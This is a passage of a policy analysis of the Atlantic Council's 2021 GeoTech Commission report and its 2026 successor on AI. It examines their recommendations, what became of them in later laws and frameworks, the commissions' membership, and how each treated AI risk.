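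Congress had already included two bills on AI research in the defence act for 2021. One, which Portman had co-sponsored, was for a national AI initiative, and the other was for a task force on shared computing resources for researchers. The act also directed the United States to lead the world in trustworthy AI. The commission therefore concluded that the country should do more in GPAI (1.3), by taking part in its leadership and expert group and helping to set its research agenda. GPAI had working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, but the commission didn't specify what the United States should try to achieve in any of them.

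Under Recommendation 3.7, the most practical AI proposal, Congress would pay for projects that use AI to improve public services in areas such as healthcare, job training and food distribution. A national laboratory or a new federally funded research center would run the programme. The commission wanted to learn how AI could reduce inequality and support workers instead of replacing them. Agencies would also acquire the data infrastructure they need for AI, which both sponsors sell.

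Trying AI out on a small scale before agencies depend on it is a good idea, but the commission also wanted the projects to increase public trust in AI. A trial should be able to show that a system doesn't work or that people are right to distrust it, and organisers who are supposed to build trust have a reason to play down such results. The commission didn't ask for independent evaluation or for a comparison with services that don't use AI. The report's summary table even lists the recommendation as "Demonstrate AI improvements", as if the outcome were already known.

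Recommendation 3.8 comes closest to regulating AI. The National Academy of Sciences would develop a framework for judging the ethical, social and governance issues in particular uses of AI, and identify where the country needs new federal rules. Government agencies, companies, academics, the public and foreign partners would all contribute. Judging each use separately makes sense, because a program that recommends films needs less scrutiny than one that helps decide who gets a loan. But the commission didn't propose any rules or suggest which uses the academy should look at first.

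Of these AI proposals, only the research goal in 1.1 is on the priority list, which leaves out 3.7, 3.8 and the proposal on GPAI. Even so, the Atlantic Council press release presented the demonstration projects as the key recommendation of chapter 3. For every other chapter, it highlighted proposals that were on the list. The Council didn't explain the exception, though better public services are easier to promote than a privacy law or a new auditor.

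### Which risks the commission covered

The commission paid most attention to harms that people and institutions cause with AI and data. It discussed biased decisions, misuse of personal data, disinformation, and authoritarian governments that use technology to monitor and control their people. It also worried that automation would displace workers. In chapter 1, it said that sharing advances in image recognition with a country that isn't an ally could help that country track armed forces from commercial satellites.

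The report's seven chapters, conclusion and first three appendices contain nothing on people losing control of AI systems, systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, or safety tests for general-purpose models. They mention a few related ideas without developing them. One of the strategy's six goals includes protocols for evaluating "emergent behaviors" in autonomous systems, and Recommendation 1.6 includes a programme to teach the public about the "brittleness" of new technologies.

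The omission is understandable, since few policymakers in Washington were discussing these risks in 2021, but researchers had been writing about loss of control for years. GPT-3 had also already shown that one model could do many different tasks. The use-by-use framework in 3.8 would fit such a model poorly, because nobody can list all its uses in advance.

The commission's views on human control also vary from chapter to chapter. In 3.7 it wanted AI to enhance human work, but in 6.5 it wanted AI to "minimize or eliminate" the need for people to control satellites and to collect and analyse the information from them, partly to speed up decisions. The commission didn't discuss which decisions people should keep, though there may be good reasons to automate a fleet of thousands of satellites. According to the Atlantic Council, Krishnan called for "guardrails" at an event on the report, for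 cases where technology makes social decisions, but neither he nor the report specified what they should be.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, published its final report almost three months before the GeoTech report came out. It had more time than the GeoTech Commission and much better access to the government. Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director* describes two years of work in which federal agencies lent the AI commission civilian and military staff and gave it classified briefings. Its task was to help maintain the American advantage in AI, whereas the GeoTech Commission covered AI alongside subjects as different as vaccines and satellites.

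The two commissions had a similar outlook. Bajraktari reported that nearly everyone his commission consulted agreed that AI was extremely powerful, that the country urgently needed to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. The GeoTech Commission also wanted the United States to lead in AI and uphold democratic values, but it put more emphasis on privacy and public services. None of the GeoTech report's seven chapters cites the other commission's final report, although the GeoTech authors were still consulting new sources in late April.

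## What happened to the recommendations and to the commission after 2021?

Congress, federal agencies and the state of Illinois have since taken several steps that resemble the commission's proposals, though most of the federal steps had begun before May 2021. Other proposals made no progress. The commission lasted until about 2023. Two years later the Atlantic Council started a second one, on AI.

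### The technology strategy and the CHIPS and Science Act

Recommendation 1.1 called for a single long-term technology strategy, with goals for six areas and yearly reviews by Congress. The closest match is in the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. It requires the White House science office to write a national science and technology strategy every four years. The act also provided about $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research, and set much higher spending targets for the federal science agencies.

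The chip funding originated outside the commission, whose recommendations didn't include it. The defence act for 2021 had already authorised the programmes. *Building Resilient Supply Chains and Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a trade-press article from OODA Loop, attributes the $52 billion figure to a 100-day supply-chain review that the Biden administration ordered in February 2021.

The science half of the act has disappointed its supporters, because Congress authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another. deBlanc-Knowles and Pan (2026) write in *AI innovation*, a chapter of the second commission's report, that funding for the main science agencies has fallen well short of the targets. Federal funding for AI research has stayed at about $3.3 billion a year for four years. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, has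 done worse. A task force set up by Congress recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. As of fiscal year 2026, the resource was getting about $30 million a year, 7 percent of that.

### Cooperation among democracies

In Recommendation 1.3, the commission asked for a new body through which democracies could coordinate technology policy. Three weeks after the report came out, the United States and the EU launched the Trade and Technology Council, where officials discussed technical standards, export controls, semiconductors and AI. The council covered much of the commission's agenda but had only two members. Its ministers met six times before President Trump returned to office, the last time in April 2024.

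The commission also wanted the United States to do more in GPAI. In July 2024 GPAI's members agreed to combine its work with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) describes a "recent pullback" by the United States from international bodies like the OECD under the Trump administration, which has concentrated on exporting American AI and made separate agreements with countries such as India and Japan. Britain has also replaced the United States as leader of an international network of government institutes that test AI.

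### The privacy standard

The national privacy standard (3.1) came closest to becoming law in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. Like the commission's version, the bill would have banned discriminatory uses of data and overridden many state laws. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, objected that it would protect Californians less than their state's law did, and the full House never voted on it. Another privacy bill stalled in the same committee in 2024. Preemption of state laws, which the commission had left vague, was one of the main obstacles both times.

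Congress has still not passed a general privacy law, and about twenty states have written their own. The second commission called for federal AI standards in the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), partly to "avoid repeating challenges seen in privacy regulation".

### AI frameworks, audits and public services

In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. It does some of what the commission wanted from Recommendation 3.8. But the commission had wanted the National Academy of Sciences to do this work and also to identify where the country needed new federal rules, and NIST's framework doesn't identify those. In 2024 NIST added guidance on generative AI, which covers risks such as invented answers and leaks of private data. The commission had approached AI use by use, which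 left a gap on general-purpose models that the new guidance partly fills.

Congress has not created the auditor of digital trust that the commission proposed (3.4). The closest development is an Illinois law signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. The law is very different from the single national auditor for the whole digital economy that the commission had imagined, because it covers a much narrower group of companies and makes the audits mandatory.

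The commission also wanted demonstration projects of how AI could improve public services (3.7). Federal agencies adopted AI without waiting for these projects, and as of April 2026 they had reported 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", according to the Atlantic Council. This growth came mainly through ordinary purchasing and White House guidance, not through a programme of trials at a national laboratory.

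### Why influence is hard to establish

The six measures below resemble the commission's proposals or appear in its report, and all of them had their origins before the report came out. The commission's honorary co-chairs had sponsored several of the bills, including two that failed:

| Measure | Where it began | Honorary co-chairs who sponsored a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chip subsidies (2022) | CHIPS for America Act, introduced in June 2020; the defence act for 2021 authorised the programmes | McCaul and Warner |
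| National AI Research Resource (2024) | A bill that became part of the same defence act | Portman |
| US–EU Trade and Technology Council (2021) | A European Commission proposal of December 2020 | None |
| NIST's AI framework (2023) | An instruction to NIST in the same defence act | None directly |
| General privacy law (not passed) | Several bills, including one DelBene first introduced in 2018 | DelBene |
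| State Department technology partnership office (bill not passed) | Warner's bill of March 2021 | Warner |

The commission's Atlantic Council report acknowledges much of what it borrowed, citing Warner's bill, the European proposal and the AI research bills. A reader who matched the recommendations with later laws could therefore easily credit the commission with other people's ideas. The order to write a national science and technology strategy is more likely to reflect the commission's influence, because it came after the report. But the idea was not new, since the White House had published a technology strategy in 2020.

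The Council's own evidence mostly shows that the commission could reach powerful people. In its review of 2021, the Atlantic Council said that the report had been "hand delivered" to Biden and Pelosi and had received "strong endorsements" from four members of Congress, who were the commission's own honorary co-chairs. Pelosi later objected to the privacy bill, so the delivery is weak evidence of influence. The review also mentions a briefing with the Department of Commerce, but that followed a different GeoTech Center report, on technical standards.

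The clearest citation of the report in a congressional record came from David Bray, the commission's former director. He listed it eighth among eleven attachments to his September 2025 statement for a House Judiciary subcommittee, but didn't discuss it in the statement (*Testimony of Dr. David Bray*, 2025). He told the subcommittee that updating existing laws, such as the Privacy Act of 1974 and the health privacy law HIPAA, was more practical than "new, sweeping AI regulations". That fits the commission's wish to judge each use of AI separately, but he didn't repeat its call for a national privacy standard.

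Stronger evidence of the commission's influence would be a bill's sponsor or an agency crediting it, or the adoption of a proposal that few others were making. Its most distinctive ideas included the trust auditor and the Global GeoTech Alliance and Executive Council (1.2), which no administration has created. Influence can also go unrecorded, as when a congressional aide remembers a chapter a year after reading it. The commission may have helped its honorary co-chairs' bills by adding respectable support, as McCaul suggested when he thanked it for backing his chips bill. But that bill already had sponsors in both parties, and a worldwide chip shortage strengthened the case for it, so it probably needed the commission's help less than most.

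### The first commission's last years

In September 2021 the Atlantic Council (2021) named Max Peterson of Amazon Web Services (AWS) as a third co-chair, alongside Goodman and Carlson, which gave AWS a co-chair again. The Council said the three would help the commission work towards the "implementation and socialization" of the recommendations.

A later Atlantic Council roster of the commission no longer includes Carlson. The roster must date from 2023 or after because it lists Portman as a former senator. Carlson's company, Splunk, kept a seat through its chief legal officer, Scott Morgan. SICPA had also replaced its representative, and Accenture's Daugherty is no longer listed. Portman later joined the Council's board.

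The center's plans for 2022 included AI Connect, a $1.3 million agreement with the State Department to promote responsible AI policies around the world. The center also planned a demonstration project with the business-information firm Dun & Bradstreet on how disruptive events affect networks of companies. Read literally, the Atlantic Council's description makes the GeoTech Commission itself the project, but the Council probably meant two separate activities. Dun & Bradstreet's chief data scientist, Scriffignano, was a commissioner, and the project would have suited the commission's proposal to stress-test supply chains with whatever data companies would share (4.4). The Council's later accounts of the commission don't mention any results.

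Bray had left for the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, by the time he testified in 2025. The GeoTech Center is now one of five efforts within the Council's technology programmes. Graham Brookie, who heads those programmes, became executive director of the second commission, and Tess deBlanc-Knowles, their senior director, helped him edit its report.

When the Atlantic Council (2025) announced the second commission, it said that the first "ran from 2021 to 2023", although its launch notice for the first dates from March 2020. The Council may have been counting from the report's publication, but it didn't explain the difference. It also summarised the first commission's subjects as technology leadership, supply chains and global health security, leaving out privacy and trust in the digital economy.

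### Who sat on the second commission

The Council launched the GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence in November 2025 to help the United States keep its lead in AI. Its co-chairs were Ron Ash and Kemba Walden. Ash was chief executive of Accenture Federal Services, as Goodman had been when he co-chaired the first commission. Walden, a former acting national cyber director, was president of the Paladin Global Institute and sat on the Council's board.

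The commission again had four honorary co-chairs from Congress, two Democrats (Senator John Hickenlooper and Representative Suzan DelBene) and two Republicans (Senator Todd Young and Representative Jay Obernolte). Of the four, only DelBene returned from the first commission. Goodman was the only working member to return, this time as an ordinary commissioner.

The new commission was more closely tied to the industry it studied than the first had been. Of its 21 working members, 14 came from companies. These companies included developers of AI models (Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI) and the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD. Six of the 13 corporate commissioners worked in external affairs, government affairs or public policy. The first commission had two academics and a group of former security chiefs, whereas the second had no one from a university. Neither had a trade unionist.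 The new commission's closest equivalent to a consumer or privacy advocate was Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet.

These members gave the result less personal backing. Council staff and contributors wrote the chapters, and the Atlantic Council said that readers should not attribute the findings to any individual commissioner or institution. The project's home page, *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, also states that the findings do not imply endorsement by all commissioners.

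The disclaimer matters most where members' interests conflict, because readers can't tell which commissioners supported which argument. According to the energy chapter, selling advanced chips to adversaries could raise prices for American companies and slow data center construction. NVIDIA, which had a seat on the commission, had won permission to sell some of its advanced chips to China a few months earlier. The supply-chain chapter is friendlier to chip makers, and its recommendations include export controls that don't undermine American companies' "commercial viability".

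### What the 2026 report recommends

The second commission published its report on 1 June 2026. It covers six areas:

| Area | Some of the main proposals |
|---|---|
| Innovation | Double non-defence AI research funding every year until it reaches $32 billion; give the National AI Research Resource lasting funding |
| Talent | A new visa for AI experts; scholarships in return for at least two years of government service; a quarterly report on AI's effects on jobs |
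| Governance | A federal framework with standards for risk levels, data, transparency and incident reporting; faster government purchasing |
| Supply chain | Incentives for chip packaging and testing; a successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents; more competitive American open models |
| Energy | Faster permits; data centers pay the full cost of infrastructure built only for them |
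| Allies and partners | Shared standards and safety information; AI attachés at important embassies; AI systems that combine American and allied technology |

The second commission called its recommendations "directional rather than prescriptive", but several are more specific than those of 2021. For example, its research target is $32 billion, a level the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had wanted the country to reach by fiscal year 2026. Doubling today's $3.3 billion every year would pass that level in the fourth year. The second commission called the target "a worthy goal" but set no new deadline.

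Its most original proposal is a national AI scorecard. Separate organisations now measure the abilities of AI models, their use by businesses, public opinion and the supply of electricity, often with different definitions. The scorecard would bring these figures together and distinguish early warnings, such as longer delays in connecting power plants to the grid, from later outcomes, such as higher productivity. This could show officials which shortage is holding the country back. But the commission didn't say which agency would run the scorecard or how to weigh an improvement in one area against a decline in another.

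Like the first commission, the second argued that the United States can't lead without public trust, and it had better evidence that trust is low. In one international survey, 38 percent of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with at least 79 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. It is less clear whether distrust keeps people from using AI, because the commission also cited a Gallup survey in which more than half of Americans aged 14 to 29 used AI at least weekly, even as they became angrier and less hopeful about it.

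### How the two commissions treated AI risk

The second commission paid much more attention to the dangers of advanced AI. Its report covers frontier models, artificial general intelligence, cyberattacks and the possible use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The co-chairs singled out Anthropic's Mythos model as a turning point for security. In the chapter on allies, Scott and Pan warn that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could undermine human control more than earlier models did. Another chapter discusses what happens to defence alliances if automated systems make life-and-death decisions faster than governments can consult each other.

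The commission's remedies were milder than these warnings. It recommended more research on testing AI systems, international safety standards, incident reporting, and sharing test results with allies. It didn't propose that developers pass a safety test before releasing a powerful model, or say what should happen if a model failed one. It also didn't examine whether a model might pursue goals its developers didn't intend, which researchers and AI companies were discussing openly by 2026.

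Its main reasons for safety work were also practical. deBlanc-Knowles and Pan argue that a serious failure could set the industry back by years and that distrust could slow adoption. On cyberattacks, the commission wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI to gain time to strengthen its defences. That makes sense if the main danger is a hostile country getting a capability first, but it helps less if the danger comes from the most advanced models themselves, since a faster race leaves less time to test them.

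The second commission did not review the first one's recommendations. Its report mentions the 2021 report once, in the chapter on talent, for highlighting vocational courses and community colleges as routes into AI work. It again called for a long-term national strategy, more trust, secure supply chains and closer work with allies, but did not ask why the earlier calls had achieved so little. It told the government that "measurement is key", but the Council has not published a scorecard for its own 38 proposals.
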